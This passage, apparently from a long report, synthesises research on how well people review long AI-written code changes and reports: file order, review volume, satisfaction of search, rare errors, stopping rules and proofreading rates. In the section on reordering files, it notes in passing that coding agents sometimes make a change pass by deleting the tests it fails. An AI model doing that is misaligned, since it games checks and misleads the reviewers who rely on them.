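Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, if a file in a five-file change has a 20% chance of a comment, a file in a 20-file change has a chance of about 6%. On average, reviewers would then comment on 1.0 file in the small change and 1.2 in the large one. This is what one would expect if reviewers have a fixed amount of attention for each pull request, but large changes may also contain more files with trivial edits that need no comment.

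Rahman and colleagues found that, after accounting for pull request size, files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than other files. Many comments concern style or ask for an explanation, so they don't prevent bugs. Difficult code also gets more comments and has more bugs, which can make useful comments look harmful.

Suppose a project has 100 difficult files and 100 easy ones. Without comments, 80% of the difficult files and 50% of the easy ones would need a later fix, and a comment lowers a file's risk by 10 percentage points. Reviewers comment on 50 difficult files and 10 easy ones. Of the 60 files with comments, 39 then need a fix (65%), compared with 85 of the 140 without (61%). The commented files look worse because most of them were difficult, even though every comment reduced the risk. Comments can therefore be useful despite the result, but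 a team can't treat a file as safe just because people discussed it.

### How much review AI-written changes get

A file's position matters most in changes with many files, and AI-written changes don't necessarily have more files. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests got longer. The share of pull requests with at least 500 lines rose from 10% to 14%, while the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of files in each pull request hardly changed, so reviewers there have more to read in each file.

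Pull requests can be much larger when AI writes the code. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post, compares two similar software projects. People wrote the code in the first with some AI help, and AI wrote all of it in the second. The median pull request had 66 lines in the first and 210 in the second, and the largest tenth had at least 600 and 1,799 lines. The post has no data on how many bugs reviewers caught, and infers from the Cisco study that they caught fewer. The projects' pull requests may also differ in size for many reasons other than AI.

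He et al. followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

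AI-written pull requests there got at least as much attention as others. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that anyone spent longer reading.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports that agents' pull requests to open-source projects merged faster and received more comments than human ones, but the differences were mostly negligible. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 agent-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests from the same open-source projects. At least one person took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

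The content of the reviews differed more. On agent-written changes, about a third of human comments were commands to AI agents or other automated tools, such as a request to run the tests again. Excluding these commands, people wrote an average of 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. A count of all comments would hide this difference, because AI reviewers wrote most of the comments on agent-written changes. Both averages include remarks like "thanks", so people wrote even fewer comments that evaluated the code.

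### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

Reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests at He and colleagues' company, though one might expect more faulty code to get through if reviewers were approving more changes without comment. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence of quality because lenient reviewers also merge nearly everything.

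The revert rate is better evidence. If twice as many errors had got through per change and developers had reverted the same share of them, the rate would have doubled. The rate stayed flat, so a large increase in obvious, serious breakage is unlikely.

The revert rate is much less informative about other errors. Unnoticed errors lead to no reverts, and when developers notice a problem, they revert a change only if they can trace the problem to that change and find undoing the change easier than fixing the problem. With AI tools, they may quickly fix problems that they would once have handled by reverting the change, which lowers the revert rate without improving the code.

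The rate is also per pull request, and the company merged far more pull requests by the end, so the same share of faulty ones would mean far more errors in the product. He and colleagues estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, AI adoption had raised the number of pull requests per developer 1.8-fold overall and 2.6-fold for bug fixes. This may be a sign that errors increased, but they could not tell whether the extra pull requests fixed new AI-written code or old bugs that developers finally had time for.

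### Reordering, rotating, recording and splitting

The easiest improvement is to read the riskiest files first, so that the safest ones are neglected if time or attention runs out. Risky files might be those that handle payments or permissions, or that have needed many fixes before. GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, recommends a similar order in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. The reviewer starts with changes to the automated tests and build settings, because agents sometimes get a change to pass by removing the tests it fails. They then look for new helper functions that duplicate existing ones, and follow the most important piece of logic from input to output.

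A simple rule is to start with the files with the most changed lines. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, applied this rule to past reviews and found that it placed files with review comments nearer the top than alphabetical order did. This support is modest because files with more changes give reviewers more to comment on, and nobody repeated the reviews in the new order.

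*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test with 29 expert reviewers. When a tool put first the files it judged most in need of attention, reviewers wrote 23% more comments and were somewhat better at identifying those files. The test measured where reviewers looked, so it doesn't show that they found more errors.

Ordering by dependency means reading a function together with the code that calls it. This helps reviewers catch contradictions between distant passages, because they still remember one passage when they reach the other. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with better working memory were better at finding errors spread over several places, which suggests that memory limits how well reviewers find such errors. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66% of reviewers wanted tools that group related files or let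 them choose the order. A reviewer can combine ordering by dependency with ordering by risk by starting with the riskiest file, reading everything closely connected to it, and then moving on to the next riskiest.

If two people review the same change, one can start at the top and the other at the bottom. Suppose each catches 57% of errors in the first file and 40% in the last, as in the experiment, and they miss errors independently. If both start at the top, together they catch about 81% of errors in the first file and 64% in the last. If they start at opposite ends, they catch about 74% in both. The average is only slightly higher, so starting at opposite ends mainly helps catch errors in the last file. It is most useful when nobody knows which files are risky. If the team does know, both reviewers should probably start with the risky files.

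Recording coverage means noting for each file whether the reviewer read it closely, skimmed it or left it unread. This takes a few seconds per file and lets the reviewer see, halfway through the budget, if they have covered only a quarter of the change. Comments can't replace this record, because a file may have no comments either because it is correct or because nobody opened it. A tool can log which files were on screen, but that overstates how much the reviewer has read.

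Some evidence links gaps in review to later defects. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three open-source systems, controlling for each component's size, complexity and earlier defects. They estimated that components with many unreviewed changes had up to two additional defects after release, and those with little reviewer involvement up to five. The link with unreviewed changes was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. The researchers counted a change as covered if it had any review, so the result only indirectly supports recording coverage file by file.

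Splitting a large change means that a file that was twentieth in the list may come first in a smaller change, and different people can review different parts. Like limits on batch size, splitting doesn't create more time per line unless the team adds hours. GitHub recommends asking for a split when a change touches more than five unrelated files or when the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence. These are reasonable signs that the parts can stand alone. If the files depend on one another, splitting them can hide contradictions that a reviewer would notice by reading them together, so it is better to keep them in one change and choose the file order deliberately.

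## Deciding when to stop looking

A reviewer with four hours doesn't have to use them all. They might find a serious error in the first hour and send the change back, or find no errors in the first 30 pages of a report and skim the last ten. People seem to make these decisions badly. In experiments where people search images for targets, they tend to miss more after they have found one, or when targets are rare.

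### Satisfaction of search

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that a colleague who had found one abnormality in an X-ray was more likely to miss another. Early writers, including Tuddenham in 1962, thought the first find satisfied the reader, who then stopped searching too soon. This explanation gave the effect its name, *satisfaction of search*. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) notes that nobody tested the explanation for about 30 years.

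In the early 1990s, Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that showed an abnormality and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot. Radiologists were worse at finding the original abnormality when the nodule was there, but they spent just as long on the image, so stopping early didn't seem to be the cause. Psychologists now often call the effect *subsequent search misses*, a name that doesn't assume a cause.

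The review by Adamo and colleagues cites an estimate that the effect accounts for up to a third of certain errors in reading medical images. It also shows how much the effect's measured size depends on how it is calculated. In a 2019 experiment, participants looked for Ts among Ls. Some displays had both an easy-to-spot dark T and a hard-to-spot pale one. There are several ways to calculate how much the dark T reduced detection of the pale one. The table gives each result as the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants.

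| Displays with both targets that count | Compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Dark T found, in either order | Pale T alone | 0.93 |
| Dark T found first | Pale T alone | 1.63 |
| Dark T found first | Pale T alone, in the same layouts | 1.50 |
| Dark T found first | Rate expected if finds don't affect each other | 0.95 |

### Why the usual measure exaggerates the effect

Most psychologists used the comparison in the second row. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that this comparison can produce an apparent effect when there is none. Suppose someone finds the hard target 65% of the time when it is alone and the easy one 90% of the time, and finding one doesn't affect finding the other. In displays with both, they find both targets 58.5% of the time and only the easy one 31.5% of the time. If they find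 the easy one first in 80% of the displays where they find both, they find the easy target and then the hard one in 46.8% of all displays with both targets.

The usual measure divides this by all the displays in which they found the easy target first:

46.8 / (46.8 + 31.5) = 59.8%

The apparent drop of 5 percentage points from 65% is an artifact of the calculation, which leaves out every display in which the person found the hard target first. In those displays, the hard target happened to be easy to see.

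Becker and colleagues then reanalysed two of their own experiments, in which 59 students looked for Os and Ts among other letters. The usual measure gave a significant effect in both, but the effect disappeared when they compared the results with the rates expected if there were no effect. In the 2019 experiment, the same correction cut the effect roughly in half, but it remained clear.

The 2019 researchers had already tried to remove the bias by comparing identical layouts with one target deleted. This works only if the layout determines how hard a target is to find. Becker and colleagues tested that assumption using the search times for single targets. Those times would have predicted the correct order in fewer than half of the layouts where people had found the pale T first. Much of the difficulty must therefore vary between viewings, for example with a person's alertness, and matching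 layouts can't correct for that.

The 2021 review, whose lead author also ran the 2019 experiment, accepts that earlier work overestimated the effect and calls the correction theoretically well founded. Its main argument is that a significant effect remains after the correction. In radiology, too, some studies counted every case and still found an effect, but Becker and colleagues cite one in which the effect became significant only after the researchers dropped the 15% of cases where readers had missed the added abnormality.

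The dispute also affects a more recent result. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) asked 34 people with breast-imaging experience and 42 students to find up to two simulated lesions per image. Participants found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone but only 29.6% of second lesions, and experience made no difference to the gap.

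This experiment used matched images, so some bias may remain. If the two lesions are equally hard to find and chance decides which one people see first, Becker's formula predicts that they will find about 35% of second lesions even if finding the first has no effect on finding the second. The real loss could then be about 6 percentage points instead of 23. It would be closer to 23 if the images determined which lesions people found.

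### Early stopping, search templates and working memory

Whatever effect remains has three main explanations. People may stop searching early after the first find. The first find may also act as a *search template*, a mental picture of what to look for, which draws attention to similar targets and away from different ones. Or it may use up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once.

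Some evidence supports the template explanation. People searching simulated baggage scans missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first. In the mammogram experiment, students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind as the first and 18.9% of those of a different kind. Experienced readers found about 29% to 30% of each kind. A template can't be the only cause, because people also miss second targets that are identical to the first.

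Searching for one thing can make people miss another, even when they haven't found anything yet. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans, and only four radiologists reported it.

The best evidence for the working memory explanation is that people found more second targets when the first one disappeared after they clicked on it. When they saw the same display again later without the first target, they did as well as they did on displays with a single target. If the budget allows a second reading, a reviewer can do something similar by reading the output afresh after the agent has fixed the errors found so far.

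Evidence on early stopping was mixed until recently. Eye-tracking studies showed that people usually keep looking after they find something, and in one study radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. But people who spent less time searching after their first find missed more.

### The ghosts-in-the-forest experiment

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested early stopping by hiding semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each of 36 scenes had three versions, one with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both, and each participant saw only one version of each. Another 24 scenes had one easy face or none. Participants clicked on each face they found, answered questions about it and continued until they decided to move on. They had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

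The 60 participants without medical training found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when there was also an easy one. The effect remained after Becker's correction. Participants who found the easy face first went on to find the hard one 46.2% of the time, compared with an expected 55.4%.

Participants also stopped sooner after finding an easy face. When they missed a hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone, but 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face, not counting the time spent reporting it. Earlier studies often included this reporting time, which could have hidden early stopping. Participants weren't short of time, since they used 18.6 of their 30 seconds per scene.

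The shorter search alone may explain the missed faces. Under the exponential detection law, cutting the time from 16.5 to 12.8 seconds would lower detection from 58% to about 49%, close to the actual 48%. This is only a rough check because it uses average times from scenes where the search failed.

Participants who searched longer after finding an easy face tended to have a smaller drop in detection when there were two faces, but the correlation was modest (−0.32). Like the other participants, a group of 18 radiologists found fewer hard faces when an easy face was also present (50.0%, compared with 68.5% alone) and stopped searching earlier after a find. Hollingworth and colleagues caution that only studies with real medical images can show what causes such misses in radiology.

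Stopping early was also partly reasonable in this experiment, because a hard face was less likely to be present when there was an easy one. Each participant saw 36 scenes with an easy face, 12 of which also had a hard one, and 24 scenes without an easy face, 12 of which had a hard one. Participants didn't know these proportions, but they did know that no scene had more than two faces. A long AI output has no such limit on errors, and finding one usually suggests that there are more.

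### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, give the two usual explanations: searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner, and they need more evidence before calling something a target. Laboratory experiments often put a target in half of the images, but according to Wolfe, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Screening misses 10% to 30% of breast cancers, though rarity is only one possible reason.

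Expecting fewer targets can have a similar effect. Cox and colleagues gave two groups of students the same displays, all with one or two targets, but told one group to expect one or two and the other to expect none, one or two. When a display had only one target and it was hard to see, the first group found it 82.6% of the time and the second 70.3%. When they found nothing, the second group gave up after 9.4 seconds on average and the first after 13.7. The researchers tested the groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

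The gap lasted for the whole session because nobody told the students what they had missed. The group that expected fewer targets also found fewer, which seemed to confirm the expectation. A reviewer of long, mostly correct outputs is in the same position. If ten long reports contain 20 errors and the reviewer catches half, they have seen one error per report. They may conclude that the reports contain half as many errors as they do, which gives them a reason to read the next one less carefully.

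This can cancel part of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of errors, and a better agent reduces the error density from 10 to 5 per 1,000 lines. If the reviewer spends the same time on each line, escaped errors fall from 3 to 1.5 per 1,000 lines. If the reviewer spends only two-thirds as long on each line, the missed share rises to 45% under the exponential law, and 2.2 errors per 1,000 lines escape. If the reviewer spends less than about 42% of the original time, more errors escape than with the worse agent.

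Feedback seems to help people find rare targets. Cox and colleagues describe experiments in which 1% of displays had a target, except in occasional runs where half did. When people got feedback only during these runs, they missed fewer of the rare targets afterwards. A team could occasionally give reviewers a passage with several planted errors, then show them which they missed. It should also tell them the error density found in full audits, which is more reliable than their own impression.

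### How far this applies to text and code

All of these experiments used images, and most searches lasted less than half a minute. Participants could see the whole image at once and usually knew what a target looked like. A reviewer reads for hours, mostly in order, and often has to work out whether something is an error. The percentages therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many errors a code reviewer misses.

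Early stopping probably takes a different form in text. Someone who finds an error on page 3 still has 37 pages to read, so they are unlikely to stop. But a code reviewer who finds a serious fault may return the change and check only the repair when it comes back. Neither review covers the rest of the change properly, although the log shows two.

In the NASA and Lucent data on software inspection, longer searches went with more defects found. This is the opposite of what we would expect if inspectors commonly stopped after finding their first defect.

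Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order is more relevant because the change had one error in the first file and one in the last. Satisfaction of search might explain some of the lower detection in the last file, but so might fatigue or haste. Comparing participants who found the first error with those who missed it wouldn't separate these explanations, since good reviewers are more likely to find both errors. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to see the same change with or without an obvious error near the start, and compare how many in each group find a subtle error later.

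The low-prevalence effect seems more likely to carry over to reading, because it depends on people's expectations and effort, which matter there too. But it isn't clear what counts as rare in a long text, because a 2,000-line change almost certainly contains an error somewhere, while most of its functions contain none. A reviewer who thinks about the whole change may stay alert longer than one who judges each function separately and keeps finding nothing.

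### What finding an error should change

How finding an error should affect the search depends on what the reviewer already knows about the number of errors. If there can be only one, finding it should end the search. If the reviewer knows the error density exactly and errors are independent, finding one shouldn't affect the search, because the expected number in the rest of the artifact stays the same. But reviewers rarely know the density, so each error they find is evidence that it is high.

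The five 40-page reports audited earlier had 2, 3, 5, 6 and 14 errors, so a new report should have about 6. The next table shows how many errors a reviewer should expect to remain in it after spending enough time to catch half of them on average. The last column assumes that error density varies between reports about as much as it did in the audits (technically, that it follows a gamma distribution fitted to the five counts).

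| Errors found so far | Expected left, same density in every report | Expected left, density varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

When error density varies between reports, each error found adds about 0.6 to the number the reviewer should expect to remain. A reviewer who has found six errors therefore has more reason to continue than one who has found one, though six may feel like enough. The 0.6 figure is uncertain because it is based on only five reports. Finding more errors would be a reason to expect fewer remaining only if the number of errors per report varied less than chance alone would produce, for example if every report had nearly the same number.

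Finding nothing should lower the estimate, but not to zero. A reviewer who reads the same amount and finds no errors should still expect 1.3. Whether they are worth looking for depends on how long the search would take and how much harm they would do.

### Lijo's rule for checking time

Lijo derives a rule for how long to check a short draft. Let *q* be the chance that the draft contains an important error. If it does, the time needed to find the error is exponentially distributed with mean *k*. Repairing the error now takes *R* minutes, but if the reviewer misses it, it takes up *c* minutes later.

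Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft had an error and the reviewer hasn't found it is q × e^(−V/k). The next minute finds it with a probability of about 1/k of that, which saves c − R minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when

q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R) / k = 1

Solving for *V* gives the checking time:

V = k × ln(q/q0), where q0 = k / (c − R)

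If *q* is below q0, any checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with it if it escapes. Then q0 is 5/590, or 0.85%.

| Chance that the draft has an error | Minutes of checking |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 |
| 2% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 12.3 |
| 30% | 17.8 |

In every row, an error escapes in 0.85% of drafts. When the AI improves, a reviewer who follows the rule therefore saves time but lets just as many errors through, until the error rate falls below q0. To let fewer through, they need a faster way to find errors, which lowers *k*, or a reason to treat escaped errors as more serious.

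Under this rule, it is also worse to trust an agent too much than too little. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the additional escaped errors are counted. One who believes it is ten times its true value loses only 7 minutes. These figures apply when the error rate is high enough for both reviewers to do some checking. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer also tended to check less and miss more errors when given a falsely low error rate.

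### Several errors and a fixed budget

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one important error. That assumption may be reasonable for the one-page briefs in his experiment, but not for a 2,000-line change with 20 errors, where a reviewer who stopped after finding the first error would miss the other 19.

If errors are independent and each takes the same average time *k* to find, the rule still works with the expected number of errors in place of *q*. Another minute of review is worthwhile while more than *k* / (*c* − *R*) errors are expected to remain. For a reviewer who covers 300 lines an hour, *k* is 400 minutes in a 2,000-line change. With Lijo's costs, they should continue until they expect only 0.68 errors to remain, which takes about 22.6 hours. For a 1,000-line change with 10 errors, it takes 11.3 hours and leaves 0.34. So even if a reviewer could take as much time as was worthwhile,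 both escaped errors and review hours would grow in proportion to length.

After four hours of reviewing the longer change, about 11 errors remain. A fifth hour would find about 1.5 more and save around 15 hours of later work. Stopping at four hours makes sense only if an escaped error adds no more than about 36 minutes of work compared with repairing it now. If it adds more, the reviewer should report that the budget is too small instead of treating the search as finished.

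If no more time is available, reviewers have to decide where to use the time they have. Wolfe describes a rule from the study of animal foraging. A berry picker should move to the next bush when the yield from the current one falls below the average for the field, where the average includes the time spent moving between bushes. A later version uses the expected yield instead of the yield so far, which suits searches where finds are rare.

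Suppose a reviewer is halfway through two 40-page reports and has found six errors in the first and one in the second. Based on the earlier table, they should expect 4.7 more errors in the first and 1.8 more in the second, so they should spend the next hour on the first. A reviewer who felt they had done enough on the first report would spend it on the second instead. However, this rule treats all errors as equally important, and Wolfe warns that it could be harmful in a clinic, where a low yield is no reason to stop looking for a patient's cancer. If the second report sets a drug dose, the reviewer should probably finish it first.

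## Knowing which errors proofreaders miss in long texts

In an extra hour of reading, a proofreader catches some kinds of error much more often than others. When people in experiments search a text for errors planted by researchers, they catch most misspellings but fewer than half of the errors that change a sentence's meaning and leave it well formed. In AI-written reports, errors of meaning and fact usually matter most.

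### Misspellings, grammar and meaning

In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) had 48 people, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 64 to 79, correct passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight errors of each type, and participants had seven minutes per passage, which is ample for such a short text. The table covers the passages that did not mark where the errors were.

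| Type of error | Example | Found and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "suonds" for "sounds" | 76% |
| Grammar | "can produces" | 63% |
| Meaning | "moon" for "sun" | 39% |

These percentages leave out errors that someone noticed but corrected wrongly, so the detection rate was probably a little higher. Older participants did as well as younger ones with spelling errors but worse with errors of grammar and meaning.

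Some misspellings produce another real word, such as "trial" for "trail", and a spelling checker may accept them. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Mouthaan and Vitello, 2022), a review of earlier research, reports that human readers have more trouble detecting a wrong word when it sounds like the right one, such as "too" for "to".

Shafto's errors of meaning were all visible in the passage itself. An attentive reader can tell that "moon" should be "sun". But if an AI-written report dates a law to 1987 and the correct year is 1978, the sentence looks normal, and the reviewer has to know the date or look it up. The 39% is therefore probably too optimistic for false claims in a report, unless the reviewer is an expert on the subject.

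### Prediction, attention and familiarity

Mouthaan and Vitello describe research showing that skilled readers often skim or skip common words and spend less time on words they can predict from context. This makes reading faster, but it may also make readers see the expected word instead of the one on the page. A missing "not" is easy to overlook for this reason. AI systems write by choosing likely words, so a false statement in their text may often be close to what the reader expects.

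Errors of meaning also take more attention to find than spelling errors. Recognizing a misspelled word is largely automatic, whereas noticing a wrong meaning requires combining several words or sentences. Shafto cites earlier work in which background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context but not at finding spelling errors. This indirectly suggests that someone who corrects commas while checking an argument has less attention left for the argument, but the experiment didn't compare people who checked for one kind of error with people who checked for both.

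In the experiments in *Proofreading familiar text*, readers detected spelling errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages, contrary to the common belief that knowing a text well hides its errors. Shafto cites a similar benefit for errors of meaning. Authors may still miss their own mistakes because they remember what they meant to write. Someone reviewing an AI-written report didn't write it, so they may well do better on a second reading than on the first.

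### What clean AI prose changes

AI-written text rarely contains misspellings or broken grammar, so a proofreader can catch a smaller share of its errors even if they find each type at the same rate as in human writing. Suppose a person's draft has 20 spelling errors, 10 grammar errors and 5 errors of meaning. At Shafto's rates, a proofreader catches about 23 of the 35, or 67%. If an AI-written draft has only the 5 errors of meaning, the same proofreader catches about 2, or 39%.

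The AI-written draft is better, since the reviewer misses only 3 errors instead of 12. But a reviewer who finds 2 errors and assumes the same 67% detection rate as in the other draft will conclude that only 1 remains. In fact, 3 errors of meaning remain, as many as in the draft full of typos. A detection rate measured on human-written text therefore shouldn't be used for AI-written text unless it is broken down by type of error.

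Clean prose might also lead readers to miss more errors of meaning, or fewer. Readers who find no typos may speed up. If they spend half as long on each sentence, the share of errors of meaning they miss rises from 61% to 78% under the exponential detection law, or about 4 of the 5. But readers who have no commas to fix may pay more attention to the content.

Cushing and Bodner, in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, found that a deliberately hard-to-read font did not help people find errors. This is evidence against the idea that anything that slows readers down makes them more careful. Typos may make readers more careful, though, because they can serve as a warning. A reader who sees three misspellings on the first page may suspect that the author was careless with the numbers too, but clean AI-written prose gives no such warning even when its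 numbers are wrong.

None of these proofreading experiments used AI-written text, so applying their findings to AI outputs is inference. Friedman and colleagues did test people on AI-generated answers, but they varied answer length, not fluency. A direct test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same AI-written report containing factual errors, add a few typos to one group's copy, and compare how many factual errors each group finds.

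### Thirty-nine discrepancies in a trial report

Readers do much worse when the errors are numbers that contradict each other. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published medical article. Half were medical students, and the others included senior doctors and scientists. The article already contained 39 discrepancies, so nobody planted any.

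For example, one table reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Another showed a measurement falling from 1,546 to 1,539 but gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Patients who had died or dropped out of the study were also listed as returning for later examinations.

On average, participants found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. Even the most frequently noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of participants. People who had published research and spent at least the typical time on the task found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

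Part of the reason seems to be that many people didn't do what the researchers had asked. Afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the article's first two tables. Many said they had looked for conclusions or compared the two groups of patients. This fits the idea that following a text's meaning gets in the way of checking its consistency. So a reviewer asked to "check the numbers" may still read them for what they imply about the treatment.

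A paid reviewer with several hours would probably do better than 4.7%. Participants were volunteers who typically spent about 20 minutes, and those who spent longer tended to find more, although the correlation was weak (0.22). The article was also an extreme case. Still, the result shows that an ordinary reading finds few errors of this kind. Even the researchers, who had studied the article at length, knew of only 37 discrepancies until participants pointed out two more. A full audit of past outputs can also miss errors.

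### Peer reviewers at a medical journal

Reviewing a research paper for a journal is closer to checking a long AI-written report than proofreading is. Peer reviewers usually work alone, know the subject and have to decide whether the conclusions hold. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received the same three papers, one after another. The researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each paper.

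The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Between papers, some reviewers attended a workshop or worked through a self-taught package, but this training had little effect. Lack of time was probably not the main reason they missed errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a later analysis of several trials, reports that these reviewers took nearly two hours per paper on average, with or without training.

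The type of error mattered here too. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, a classic flaw they would know to look for. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were less reliable at catching errors about the study's context.

A smaller BMJ test in 1998 had a similar result. The editors put eight errors into a paper. The 221 people who reviewed it commented on an average of two, and 16% commented on none.

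Some reviewers noticed more errors than they reported, though. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one participant in that test recalled telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws. The participant listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. That was a sensible way to review an unpublishable paper, but it makes detection look worse than it was. A team that measures its reviewers with planted errors should ask them to list every error they find, even after they decide to send the report back.

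### Spreadsheets checked alone and in groups

Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because a wrong formula, like a false claim in fluent prose, can look normal. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three, and took steps to keep them from hurrying. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%.

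The groups never found an error that all three members had missed when working alone, so merging three clear written lists would have worked as well as a meeting.

If every error were equally hard and readers missed errors independently, three people who each catch 63% would together catch about 95%. The groups caught 83%, which is what 1.8 independent readers would catch on the same assumptions. The second and third readers together therefore added less than one more independent reader would have, probably because some errors were hard for everyone.

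When review hours are fixed, adding a second reader leaves less time for the first, so the second is most valuable if they know things the first doesn't. For an AI-written market report, an accountant and a lawyer would probably miss fewer of the same errors than two accountants would.

### Length, fatigue and breaks

There is little evidence on long texts. Shafto's passages would each fill less than a page, and the BMJ reviewers read whole papers, but neither study varied the length of the text or reported whether people missed more errors towards the end. The closest evidence on the effect of position is Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order, which used code.

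*What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022) reviews 26 experiments on screens and paper. The proofreading tasks varied greatly in length, but they also differed in their screens and subject matter, and most participants were university students, so comparing the long tasks with the short ones would reveal little about fatigue. Mouthaan and Vitello suggest giving proofreaders shorter sections or more time when a text is hard to check, but they call their recommendations tentative and say they need testing. None of these studies measured whether breaks help people find errors in text.

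The exponential law can give a rough idea of how less time per page would affect error detection. Shafto's participants had seven minutes for 350 words, or 50 words a minute. At that pace, a 40-page report with 500 words a page would take 6 hours 40 minutes. A reviewer with four hours would have 60% of the time per word that Shafto allowed, or 30% if the report were 80 pages.

| Type of error | Caught in 40 pages | Caught in 80 pages | Increase in escaped errors |
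|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 58% | 35% | 3.1-fold |
| Grammar | 45% | 26% | 2.7-fold |
| Meaning | 26% | 14% | 2.3-fold |

The last column assumes that the longer report contains twice as many errors of each type. Missed spelling errors increase the most because the reviewer caught most spelling errors in the shorter report. Missed errors of meaning come closest to growing in proportion to length, but only because the reviewer already missed most such errors at 40 pages.

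These figures are extrapolated from very short texts. They would be too low if Shafto's participants finished early, and too high if a reviewer gets tired or has forgotten page 5 by page 70.

A team could test the effect of position by planting errors in the first and last thirds of past reports. It should swap the two sets of errors for half of the readers, so that the hard ones don't all end up in one place. Reliably telling a detection rate of 50% from one of 40% takes about 390 errors in each third, for example 39 readings with ten errors per third. But 20 planted errors in a report is unusually many, which could make people read more carefully. Using fewer errors and more readings would be slower but more realistic.

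### Separate passes for form, fact and consistency

A reviewer can make separate passes for form, facts and consistency. None of these studies tested separate passes directly. The case for them rests on the different detection rates for different errors, and on the many readers in Cole's study who drifted from looking for discrepancies to interpreting the results. With fixed hours, each pass takes time from the others, so the passes should involve different work rather than three full readings at triple speed.

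A spelling and grammar checker can find most errors of form in AI-written text, and a person needs to look only at what it flags. It will miss some wrong words that are spelled correctly, so the reviewer should still correct any they notice later.

In the fact-checking pass, the reviewer should mainly open sources, because rereading can't reveal a plausible wrong date. If each claim takes three minutes to look up, the reviewer can check 40 in two hours. In a report with several hundred claims, many will remain unchecked, and the reviewer should record which ones.

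To check consistency, the reviewer can list every figure, name and definition that appears more than once and compare the entries, without following the argument. Much of this is arithmetic that a short program can do. A program that knows the size of each group could have flagged both the 18.1% and the −29.3 in the trial report in less than a second, and an AI reviewer could help extract the numbers. This is probably the easiest improvement to make, given how few of these errors people find by reading.

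### Reading aloud, layout and fresh readers

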